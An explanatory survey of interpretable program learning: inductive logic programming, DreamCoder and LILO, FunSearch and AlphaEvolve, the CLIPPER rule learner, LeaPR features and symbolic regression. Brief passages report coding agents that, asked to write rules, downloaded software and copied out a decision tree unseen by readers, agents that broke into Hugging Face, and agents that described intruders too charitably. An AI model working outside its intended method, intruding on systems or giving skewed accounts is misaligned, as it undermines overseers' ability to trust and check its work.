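To show that Ada is Dan's ancestor, a computer starts with the second rule. Ada is Ben's parent, so it only needs to show that Ben is Dan's ancestor. Ben is Cleo's parent, so it only needs to show that Cleo is Dan's ancestor, which follows from the first rule.

The background facts B and the learned rules H must together logically imply every positive example and no negative example. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) calls these conditions completeness and consistency.

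Some ILP systems also invent relations, or predicates, that the user did not supply. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, give the example of learning "grandparent" from facts about mothers and fathers only. Without a word for "parent", this takes four rules, one for each combination. An invented predicate reduces them to three:

`grandparent(X, Y) :- new1(X, Z), new1(Z, Y).`
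`new1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).`
`new1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).`

The name `new1` is a placeholder, and the reader has to work out that it means "parent". That is easy here but much harder in a large program with many invented predicates.

### Learning from failed programs

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced Popper, an ILP system that uses each failed program to rule out others. In their example, Popper has to learn how to find the last letter of a word. The positive examples are "a" for "laura" and "e" for "penelope". The negative examples are "m" for "emma" and "e" for "james". Popper tries short programs first:

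1. "Take the first letter" fits neither positive example, so it is too specific. Extra conditions could only make it fit fewer cases, so Popper discards every version that adds them. It also discards any non-recursive program that includes this rule, because the rule contributes nothing.
2. "Take the second letter" happens to fit both positive examples, but it also gives "m" for "emma", so it is too general. Further rules could not undo that mistake, so Popper discards every program that adds rules to this one.
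3. "Reverse the word and take the first letter" fits all four examples, and Popper returns it.

Popper never discards the shortest correct program, so if a correct program exists within the limits the user sets, and every candidate eventually stops running, it will return one of minimum length.

Cropper and Morel tested how much this discarding helps using a simple game that a player wins by pressing certain buttons. Given 200 wins and 200 losses, Popper had one minute to work out which buttons mattered. With 200 buttons, of which 10 mattered, there were about 10¹⁶ possible rules, and Popper found the right one. A version that just avoided repeating failed programs could handle 200 buttons only when one of them mattered. *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends Popper to identify which part of a program caused the failure. If two conditions in a long rule exclude every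 positive example, the search can drop every rule that contains that pair. This greatly reduced learning times.

### Learning rules from data with errors

The original Popper needed every label to be correct. If someone had mistakenly listed "m" for "emma" as a positive example, Popper would have rejected the right program. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) avoids this problem with ∂ILP, which learns rules by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks.

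∂ILP generates candidate rules from a user-supplied template. It gives each candidate a weight and converts the weights into probabilities. It then applies all candidates to the background facts at once, giving each conclusion a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true) that depends on the weights. It compares these values with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. The candidates with the highest weights form the program. Because ∂ILP minimises error rather than requiring a perfect fit, it can still find the right rules when a few labels are wrong.

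Evans and Grefenstette deliberately switched some of the labels and measured the mean squared error on test data:

| Relation to learn | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a list | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Connection between points in a network | 0 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Being someone's son | 0 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |

∂ILP also learned to identify multiples of three from only the numbers 0 to 6, and its rules work for numbers of any size. But only 10% of runs succeeded, because the result depends on the random starting weights. A user can run it many times and keep the program with the lowest training error. Memory is a more serious limitation, and it restricted ∂ILP to relations between at most two things. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) presents a newer system that needs no rule templates. When a moderate share of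 the labels were wrong, it recovered the correct rules much more reliably than earlier systems of this type.

### Building a library

Programmers avoid writing the same code repeatedly by turning it into a function that they can reuse. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that does this as it learns. It starts with a set of problems and a few basic operations, then repeats three phases:

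1. *Wake.* DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the problems, and a neural network determines which candidates it tries first.
2. *Abstraction.* It looks for code that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful pieces to its library as new functions.
3. *Dreaming.* It trains the neural network on problems it has already solved and on invented ones. To invent a problem, it assembles a random program from the library and runs it to produce examples. The real problems usually number only 100 to 200, too few to train the network.

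DreamCoder's abstraction phase minimises the combined description length of the library and the solutions that use it. Suppose a piece of code 12 symbols long appears in 10 solutions, taking up 120 symbols. If DreamCoder stores it once and replaces each copy with a one-symbol name, the total falls to 22. Two programs can do similar things in different ways, which can hide the code they share, so DreamCoder also considers rewritten versions of each solution. It extracted `map`, a standard function that applies any operation to each item in a list, from one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number.

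The library speeds up the search by reducing the number of steps needed to write a program, and the network speeds it up by reducing the number of plausible choices at each step. Ellis and colleagues call the number of choices the breadth of the search and the number of steps its depth, and note that the difficulty is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth. With 10 choices and 12 steps, there are 10¹² programs to consider. If new library functions halve the number of steps but double the choices, there are 20⁶, or 64 million. If the network then narrows the choices to four per step, only 4⁶, or 4,096, remain.

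DreamCoder learned to sort lists in this way. It first built a function that filters a list, used that to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. Its sorting program takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. DreamCoder found this program, which calls five functions, in less than 10 minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program needs 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

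On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within 10 minutes before training and 79.6% afterwards. The best competitor solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under the same conditions. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, a form of symbolic regression (the search for a short formula that fits numbers). In doing so, it built functions for vector arithmetic and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. When Ellis and colleagues supplied only a minimal set of operations from 1959, DreamCoder rebuilt the standard functions for processing lists, but this took about a year of total processor time.

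### Do learned functions stay readable?

Ellis and colleagues describe DreamCoder's libraries as interpretable, and the sorting program supports this. But a reader must understand each library function to follow the program, and DreamCoder does not give its functions meaningful names. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) object that the libraries are "not necessarily interpretable", because reading them takes expertise in the subject and in an abstract programming notation.

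LILO shows a language model how other programs use each new function, then asks it to name and describe the function. The model gave the name `vowel_regex` to a function that matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. Later functions build on the name, so "not `vowel_regex`" matches consonants. The descriptions are not always right. In a drawing task, the model described a length as doubling although it stays constant, and it named two polygon-drawing functions after their inner steps instead of the shapes they draw.

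Names also affect how well a language model can use the library itself. Grand and colleagues measured the average share of test problems solved in three areas:

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model, unnamed library | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model, named library | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
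| Language model and program search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| LILO (named library and program search) | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

The language model did worse in all three areas when it was given a library of unnamed functions. Naming the functions recovered part of the loss in two areas, but the model still did best without a library unless it could also use program search. LILO's clearest advantage was in drawing, where its results varied widely between runs.

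Later research casts more doubt on library learning. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) studied two systems in which language models build libraries for solving mathematical problems, and found that the models almost never reused what they had stored. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined one of these systems, LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas, small proved results meant to help with later proofs. None of its successful proofs reused a lemma word for word. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, against 23.1% for a simpler method with the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%.

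Reuse helps more when problems build on one another. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with poker hands, disguised as descriptions of trains so that language models would not recognise the game. A language model invents and names predicates, Prolog (a logic programming language) runs them on examples, and the model revises them using the results. An ILP system then learns the final rules. On its own, the ILP system learned none of the nine types of hand, or six if each card had a fixed position. With ADVENT, it learned the correct rule in 80% of attempts, averaged over seven language models. Without Prolog's checks, the figure was 58%. Access to earlier predicates raised success on straight flushes from 63% to 94%, because the rule combines predicates from flushes and straights. On plain flushes, which need no earlier predicates, success fell from 100% to 91%.

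The rules also became easier to read. With fixed card positions, "one pair" had needed ten rules, one for each pair of positions. ADVENT's version is a single line:

`one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).`

Even this rule can mislead, because it is also true of three of a kind and a full house. The negative examples for each hand included only lower-ranked hands, so the data for "one pair" contained nothing to distinguish it from better hands.

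### Logic programs, neural networks and safety

Learned logic programs have several advantages over neural networks where safety matters. A user who can write a requirement in logic can add it to the background knowledge, and the search will reject programs that contradict it. The user also controls which relations a program may use and how long it can be, whereas nobody fully understands why neural networks learn some solutions rather than others. To check a finished program, a computer can add the negation of a requirement to it and look for a contradiction, which would prove that the program meets the requirement. Such checks can be very slow in the worst case for both kinds of model, but they are often easy for logic programs. If a rule turns out to be wrong, someone can delete or replace it without retraining the model.

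Each advantage has limits. Many requirements, especially human values, are hard to write in logic. Restricting the search in detail can amount to writing the program by hand. Renaming a relation or repeating an example does not change what an inductive logic programming (ILP) system can learn, but reversing one example's label can produce a completely different program. Systems that tolerate errors, such as ∂ILP, treat requirements given as examples as preferences, so the learned program may violate them.

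ILP's biggest limitation is that it needs data already in symbols, such as "Ada is Ben's parent", and most data are not in that form. Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it could learn rules from images. But nobody can read how the network recognises a digit, so the combined system loses some of the transparency that makes ILP attractive.

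ILP has also fallen far behind neural networks on most tasks, including some where it once did well. King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that researchers used ILP in 1992 to model how variants of an antibiotic bind to their target. Adam, the first machine to make scientific discoveries through its own experiments, represented its hypotheses in logic. Researchers had earlier learned readable rules for predicting protein structure, but a neural network called AlphaFold 2 made the decisive advance. Far fewer people work on ILP than on neural networks, which may partly explain the gap.

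Recent systems combine ILP with neural networks. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) used Popper to learn how family relations combine, for example that a father's mother is a grandmother, and then used these rules to check language models' reasoning about family puzzles. When a step breaks a rule, their system corrects the step and has the model redo the later ones. On puzzles with chains of 8 to 10 relations, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.9% to 71.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gains are not due to Popper alone, because Chen and Ma used a table of correct answers to fill gaps in the learned rules. People can read and correct the rules, but the rules cannot guarantee a right answer, because the language model may still misread the story.

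## What changes when a language model writes the program?

The search methods described so far assemble programs from a fixed stock of parts, such as a list of yes-or-no tests or the functions of a small language. A large language model has learned from a lot of human-written code, so it can propose whole functions in an ordinary language such as Python. Many of its proposals are wrong, so researchers pair the model with an evaluator, a conventional program that runs each proposal on data and scores it. The best proposals go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on, and the cycle repeats. The finished program runs without the language model, so a person can follow its decisions without understanding the model that wrote it.

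### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem. Each point has n coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Three points lie on a line if their sum in every coordinate is divisible by 3. With n = 2, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, but adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians want the largest cap set for each n, and they know its size only up to n = 6.

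The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. This skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch looks only for the function that assigns the priorities, and the score is the number of points in the final set. The search keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, and repeats these steps:

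1. Choose an island at random and pick two of its programs, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Put both in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one named `priority_v0` and the other `priority_v1`, followed by the first line of an empty function named `priority_v2`.
3. Have the language model complete the empty function.
4. Insert the new function into the skeleton and run it. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
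5. Otherwise, store it with its score in the same island.

FunSearch picks a program with score s with probability roughly proportional to exp(s/T). If T is 2, for example, it picks a program that finds 12 points about 2.7 times as often as one that finds 10. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one from the top program of a surviving island. This prevents the whole search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea.

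After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The result was a short program, which the researchers simplified by hand into an explicit construction.

Reading the code helped even more in the related problem of how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. A first program raised the proven lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program treated the coordinates in four matching groups of three, so they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry. The smaller search space let them tackle larger cases, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The best known upper bound is 2.756.

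FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The standard rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Suppose every item has a size of at least 20, and an item of size 30 arrives when two bins have 35 and 60 units free. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 5 that no item can fill. FunSearch's rules usually choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger, more useful gap. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

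Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model made little use of the context of each problem and mainly supplied varied, valid code with occasional good ideas. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same kind of loop on eight tasks. How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its score from a single attempt. The novelty of its proposals explained almost none.

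### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to much larger programs.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | one function of 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to test a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Proposals needed | millions | thousands |
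| Scores to improve | one | one or several |

For long files, the model returns a list of edits instead of rewriting the whole program. Each edit gives a passage to find and its replacement. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones. To save time, AlphaEvolve runs easy tests first and puts only the promising candidates through the slower ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One of its programs now schedules jobs in Google's data centres. Google Cloud reports that the program recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

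The larger scope makes the results harder to read. FunSearch favours short programs automatically, while AlphaEvolve's users have to ask for simplicity, for example by having another language model grade programs on it. AlphaEvolve can also write a program that searches for the answer instead of one that constructs it. Reading such a program shows how the search works, but not why the answer has the form it does.

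The results also depend on the evaluator, which users usually write themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source systems of the same type that developers have released since AlphaEvolve. In *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026), Peng, Lan and colleagues let the model run its own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. In bin packing and job scheduling, this produced better programs on average than an otherwise identical system without experiments, with all three models they tried.

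### CLIPPER

Mathematical problems like these have exact scores. In ordinary machine learning, the evaluator can only measure how well a program fits a limited set of examples. CLIPPER, which Kumar and colleagues built for this setting, keeps SLIPPER's outer loop, which reweights the examples after each rule. Only the search for each rule changes:

1. CLIPPER draws up to 100 training examples, favouring those with high weights.
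2. It shows them to a language model as a table, with the column names and correct answers, and asks for one rule. The rule is a short Python function that returns "true" if several conditions all hold.
3. It runs the rule on the full training set. If the rule separates the two classes well enough, CLIPPER keeps it and calculates its weight. Otherwise, CLIPPER adjusts the default prediction.
4. It updates the weights of the examples and starts the next round.

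In one version, the model can test a few candidate rules on the full training set before it answers. The table below shows the rules it tried in the first round of one run, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000. The last column is SLIPPER's search score, √p − √q, where p and q are the weights of the positive and negative examples the rule covers.

| Candidate rule | p | q | √p − √q |
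|---|---|---|---|
| Married, with at least a bachelor's degree | 0.158 | 0.026 | 0.23 |
| The same, and works at least 40 hours a week | 0.141 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| Capital gains above $7,000 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Married, degree, 40 hours, and aged at least 30 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

The model submitted the last rule and CLIPPER kept it, although the rule about capital gains scores higher. A conventional search would not choose the lower-scoring of two rules it had already tested.

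Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight public datasets. The tasks were to predict income, college attendance, reoffending, loan repayment, strokes, whether a bank's customer will accept an offer, whether a telephone customer will leave, and whether water is safe to drink. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. College attendance has too few examples for the larger tests, so these averages for 1,200 training examples cover the other seven:

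| Method | Information used to write each rule | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER | 100 examples | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER | 100 examples | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER | all 1,200 examples | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 100 examples, plus the best single test on each feature | 21.7% |

With the same 100 examples per round, the language model wrote better rules than SLIPPER's search found at all nine training sizes. But SLIPPER can easily search all the data, and when it did, it had a lower error than the basic version of CLIPPER once there were more than about 500 training examples. In preliminary tests, the language model's error rose slightly when it was shown 400 examples instead of 100, and it made counting errors on long tables. The hints, which come from SLIPPER's search, make up for this. With them, CLIPPER had a lower error than SLIPPER at every training size except the largest, 2,000 examples,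 where CLIPPER's error was 21.6% and SLIPPER's was 21.3%.

The rule sets were mostly short, with a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data. With 2,000 examples, basic CLIPPER kept 9.6 rules on average and SLIPPER kept 8.9. Extra information made the sets longer, and one version that used both hints and testing produced sets of 1 to 74 rules.

CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on two collections of spam and three of customer reviews. With 750 training examples, SLIPPER's average error was 26.0%. CLIPPER's was 16.4% when it could test only for the presence of words, as SLIPPER does, and 14.8% when it could also use regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. Rules can also extract values. One regular expression finds a patient's age in a medical note by matching the number before "-year-old".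 On ten such quantities, Python rules written by the small model scored 93.7 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness. Rules that the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model, scored 95.3.

### The contribution of background knowledge

A person who sees columns named "age" and "education" has some idea of how they relate to income. To test whether the language model also benefits from meaningful names, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of all the datasets, columns, classes and categories with codes such as `a01` and `v1`, keeping the numbers and the choice of examples the same. With 250 training examples, CLIPPER's average error on the eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which doesn't use the names, had an error of about 23% on the same training sets, whether it used 100 examples per round or all of them, so CLIPPER was better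 than SLIPPER with meaningful names but worse without them.

The effect varied widely. Error rose by 3.3 percentage points for drinking water, 2.7 for telephone customers and 2.5 for reoffending, and hardly changed for loan repayment. It fell by 2.2 points for college attendance, although that estimate is uncertain, so names can apparently mislead the model as well as help it.

The language model's role in CLIPPER is quite different from its role in FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al.). FunSearch could make a million attempts because its evaluator was exact, so the model only had to produce something useful now and then. CLIPPER runs for at most about 100 rounds and had no more than 2,000 examples on the tabular datasets, so the model's prior knowledge of which patterns are plausible matters much more.

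### Asking for the whole program at once

CLIPPER's loop also matters. When Kumar and colleagues asked the same model for a complete classifier in a single prompt, its error at 250 examples was 23.9%, compared with 23.2% for the equivalent version of CLIPPER. At 1,200 examples the gap was wider, with errors of 24.8% and 22.4%. A simpler loop that removes covered examples, as RIPPER does, did about as well as boosting. Changing the language model made little difference, since six models, including one small enough to run on a single computer, came within 1.5 points of one another.

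In *RuleChef*, an intermediate approach, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) ask a model for a whole set of rules, group the mistakes, and ask the model to patch the rules. They tested it on finding personal information in European Court of Human Rights decisions. The scores below, out of 100, again combine accuracy and completeness.

| Method | Dates, quantities and code numbers | Names, places and other personal details |
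|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Repeated patches | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Repeated patches that must pass a test on held-out examples | 83.5 | 44.4 |

The language model's first patterns for dates and case numbers were good because it had already learned what these look like. Patching the patterns without a held-out test made them worse, because the model fitted them to the particular mistakes it had seen. RuleChef also discounts rules with little evidence behind them. At the usual 95% confidence level, it gives a cautious accuracy estimate of about 34% to a rule that was right both times it was applied, and about 89% to one that was right 95 times out of 100.

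RuleChef's 22 rules found 72% of the personal information in complete court decisions, compared with 92% for a neural network trained for the task. Someone anonymising documents could read all 22 rules, but would still have to find the remaining 28% another way. Kumar and colleagues also compared RuleChef with CLIPPER at sorting bank customers' questions into five types, using the same small model for both. With 200 training questions, CLIPPER got 8.0% wrong and RuleChef got 39.7% wrong. RuleChef's rules gave no answer for about half of the questions, partly because RuleChef tended to replace several specific rules with one broad pattern when revising them.

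Kumar and colleagues gave general coding agents, which can write and run their own programs, 250 examples and asked for a short series of if-then rules. The agents often wrote search code and used its results instead of studying the examples, which the researchers had not intended. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol model downloaded standard machine learning software. In one of these, it fitted a decision tree and copied out the tree's tests as ordinary if-then rules. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, and its lead over CLIPPER shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 0.6. The rules had the required form in both cases, and a reader could not have told from them how Sol had found them.

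Sol's shortcut is reasonable for someone who only wants accurate, readable rules, but it matters in research on whether language models can write rules. It shows that established search algorithms are still good at this job. CLIPPER with hints also combines a language model with a search algorithm. Its main advantage over the agents is that it costs about $0.04 per run, compared with $0.39 to $1.02 for four of the stronger models.

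### Features written as code

Rules test features of an input, but images and chess positions don't come with convenient features like the columns of a table. A decision tree that can only test which piece stands on a particular square will play chess very badly. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) introduces LeaPR models, in which language models write features as Python functions that each turn an input into a number, and decision trees combine the numbers.

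They propose two ways to learn the features. The first, F2, follows FunSearch. It trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by voting or averaging, and measures how much the forest relies on each feature. It then shows the language model some of the features with these scores and asks for better ones. The second, D-ID3, grows a single tree. It finds the leaf with the most errors, describes the path to that leaf, and asks the language model for features that would separate the cases there. At one leaf that mixed up handwritten 5s and 8s, the language model wrote a function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since an 8 has none and a 5 has two.

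The chess models estimated White's chance of winning. Poesia and Sampaio also used these estimates to pick moves and counted how often those moves matched the ones picked by Stockfish, the strongest public chess program.

| Chess model | Training positions | Correlation with Stockfish's estimates | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 0.306 | 14.5% |
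| LeaPR (D-ID3, GPT-5 mini) | 200,000 | 0.789 | 33.5% |
| Neural network | 50 million | 0.795 | 30.3% |
| Neural network | 500 million | not reported | 58.5% |

LeaPR needed far fewer examples than the neural network to reach a similar level, but training on more than 200,000 positions barely improved it, while the network kept improving. The best LeaPR model was 96.9% accurate on handwritten digits and 88.5% on small pictures of clothes, compared with 98.8% and 90.9% for the best neural network. A random forest on the raw pixels reached 95.6% and 88.3%, so the code features added little to these two tasks. LeaPR scored 98.8 out of 100 at distinguishing human-written from AI-written text, close to the 99.0 of a specialised neural detector.

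Poesia and Sampaio describe these models as interpretable. Each feature is easy to understand on its own, but the full models are not. After D-ID3 grows its tree, the method keeps only the features, and the final predictor is a forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep, over up to 1,000 features. The features for one chess model take up to 50,000 lines of code. A single prediction can involve up to 500 × 50 = 25,000 tests, and a reader would need to know what each tested function does. In Lipton's terms, such a model has some decomposability but no simulatability. Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method also applied to black boxes, to find out what their models relied on.

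Readable features did make those explanations more useful. Two of the three most important features for detecting AI-written text measured the share of curly quotation marks and the share of text in parentheses. Human writers in the dataset used either all curly or all straight quotation marks, while AI-written texts often mixed them. A change in formatting could remove that pattern, which readers couldn't tell from the score of 98.8 alone. Another LeaPR model classified birds as land birds or water birds. It recognised every land bird photographed against land but only 84% of those photographed against water. For one of its mistakes, two of the three most important features measured vegetation in the background.

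### Knowledge from an unreadable source

On a small dataset, a language model can use knowledge that a conventional search would have to learn from scratch, but nobody can inspect where that knowledge came from. Most of the datasets in these experiments have been public for years, so the test answers may have been in a model's training data. The experiment with renamed columns can't rule this out, because familiar names could trigger recall of a particular dataset as well as of general facts about income or water. FunSearch's cap sets are safer evidence, since the model could not have memorised a construction that nobody had found.

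Kumar and colleagues checked for contamination with economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. The task was to identify papers that use machine learning. At 750 examples, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% with the full text, and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. When both could test only for the presence of words, CLIPPER's error rose to 9.0%. CLIPPER was ahead in this word-only comparison with 400 examples or fewer, so its knowledge still helped when data were scarce. Its lead with more data came from being able to write richer patterns.

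Bias is harder to test for. CLIPPER rejects rules that the training data contradict, but a stereotype that also holds in the data will pass. The income rule above requires a person to be married, and a reader can notice that condition and delete it. But the rules don't show which patterns the model never proposed because they didn't fit the associations it learned in pretraining. Hiding the column names would reduce the influence of those associations, though it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. They also warn that accurate, executable rules are not enough to make a classifier suitable for decisions about individuals.

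Researchers sometimes use rules to avoid a model's bias. When the research organisation METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions that classified the intruders' messages. Kumar and colleagues point out that the AI agents could have classified the messages directly, but METR had found that these agents tended to describe the intruders' reasoning too charitably. A regular expression treats every message the same way, and an investigator can check it.

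Such checks become less practical as programs grow. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. The most common type of edit adjusted such constants, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

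A high score could also be misleading. On programming contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, two systems raised their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

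## Can a learned formula or program serve as a scientific theory?

Scientists who fit a formula to data usually want a theory that predicts accurately, holds under conditions nobody has measured yet, and describes the process that produces the data. They can read a learned formula or program as a hypothesis about that process, but a good fit alone does not show that the hypothesis is true.

### Searching for a formula

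Symbolic regression usually represents each candidate formula as an expression tree. In the tree for a × √t, the multiplication is at the top, the constant a and the square root are below it, and the variable t is below the square root. The number of nodes, four in this tree, is a common measure of a formula's complexity.

The standard search method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random trees and changes them over many generations, keeping those that fit well. Mutation alters one part of a tree, for example by turning √t into log t. Crossover moves a branch from one tree to another, so a × √t and b + c × t might produce b + c × √t. An optimiser then finds the constants that give each new formula the lowest error.

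A correct formula can look wrong if the optimiser fits its constants badly. In one problem that Peng and colleagues used, a population grows under a force that rises and falls at a fixed frequency. Several methods proposed the correct formula, but their optimiser settled on the wrong frequency, and the formula did little better than predicting the average. Peng and colleagues' system, AgenticEvolve, solved the problem by trying many frequencies and fitting the other constants at each one.

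PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, evolves several populations of trees at once. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and the user has to choose among them.

### Choosing among formulas

Suppose a student dips the end of a dry paper strip in water and measures how far the water has climbed.

| Minutes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
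| Height (cm) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

For the formula a × √t, the best value of a is the sum of √t × height divided by the sum of t, which is 78.17 / 39, or about 2.00. The next table compares this formula with five others, each with its best constants.

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Predicted height at 25 minutes (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.07 | 1 | 0.446 | 5.1 |
| 0.754t | 3 | 0.422 | 18.9 |
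| 2.00√t | 4 | 0.0049 | 10.0 |
| 2.54 + 0.389t | 5 | 0.0052 | 12.3 |
| 2.05 + t(0.551 − 0.0125t) | 9 | 0.0042 | 8.0 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 21 | 0 | 17,502 |

The straight line with five nodes is more complex and less accurate than 2.00√t, so the student can drop it. The other five formulas form the frontier of accuracy against complexity, because each is more accurate than every simpler formula.

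PySR scores each formula on the frontier by how much the logarithm of the error falls per extra node. Going from three nodes to four scores about 4.5, while the next five nodes score only 0.03 each. Peng and colleagues discarded formulas whose error was more than 1.5 times the lowest, then took the one with the highest score. With a limit of ten nodes, this rule selects 2.00√t. Without a limit, only the polynomial would remain after the first step, and it passes through every point and predicts that the water will climb 175 metres.

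The measurements barely distinguish the square root from the straight line, but the student also knows that the strip was dry at the start. The square root gives a height of 0 at time 0, while the straight line gives 2.5 cm. One more measurement, at 25 minutes, would tell the three plausible formulas apart.

### Discovering formulas or recalling them

Language models can suggest formulas that make scientific sense, but they may be recalling them from memory. When Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 100 well-known physics equations to find, its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests recall. They designed their benchmark, *LLM-SRBench*, to prevent this. In 111 of its problems, they rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable. In the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) in a formula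 for the speed of a chemical reaction. *A-SR* (2026) points out that rearranged equations can keep recognisable parts and that problem descriptions still provide useful information.

The best system in 2025 solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems and 28.1% of the invented ones. Recent systems score much higher, but these scores mostly measure numerical fit rather than whether the formula is right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, gave a small language model a library of numerical tools. On 79.1% of the invented problems, its formula was within 1% of the true value at every test point. PySR reached 29.5%, even though its score ignored the worst 5% of test points. *InsightSR* (2026) reports 80.2% on the rearranged problems, with a looser tolerance of 10%.

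Li and colleagues developed their tools on problems from the same benchmark, which may have helped their results. The tools alone, all run in a fixed order without a language model, solved 77.5% of the invented problems. On a separate set of 240 physics problems, the full system solved 63.8% and PySR 28.3%.

Peng and colleagues checked both fit and structure on 12 of the invented problems, with one run per method. They counted a formula's structure as correct if it matched the true formula's, apart from extra terms too small to matter.

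| Method | Accurate outside the training range | Right structure |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 12 | 11 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 8 | 6 |
| SR-Scientist | 8 | 6 |
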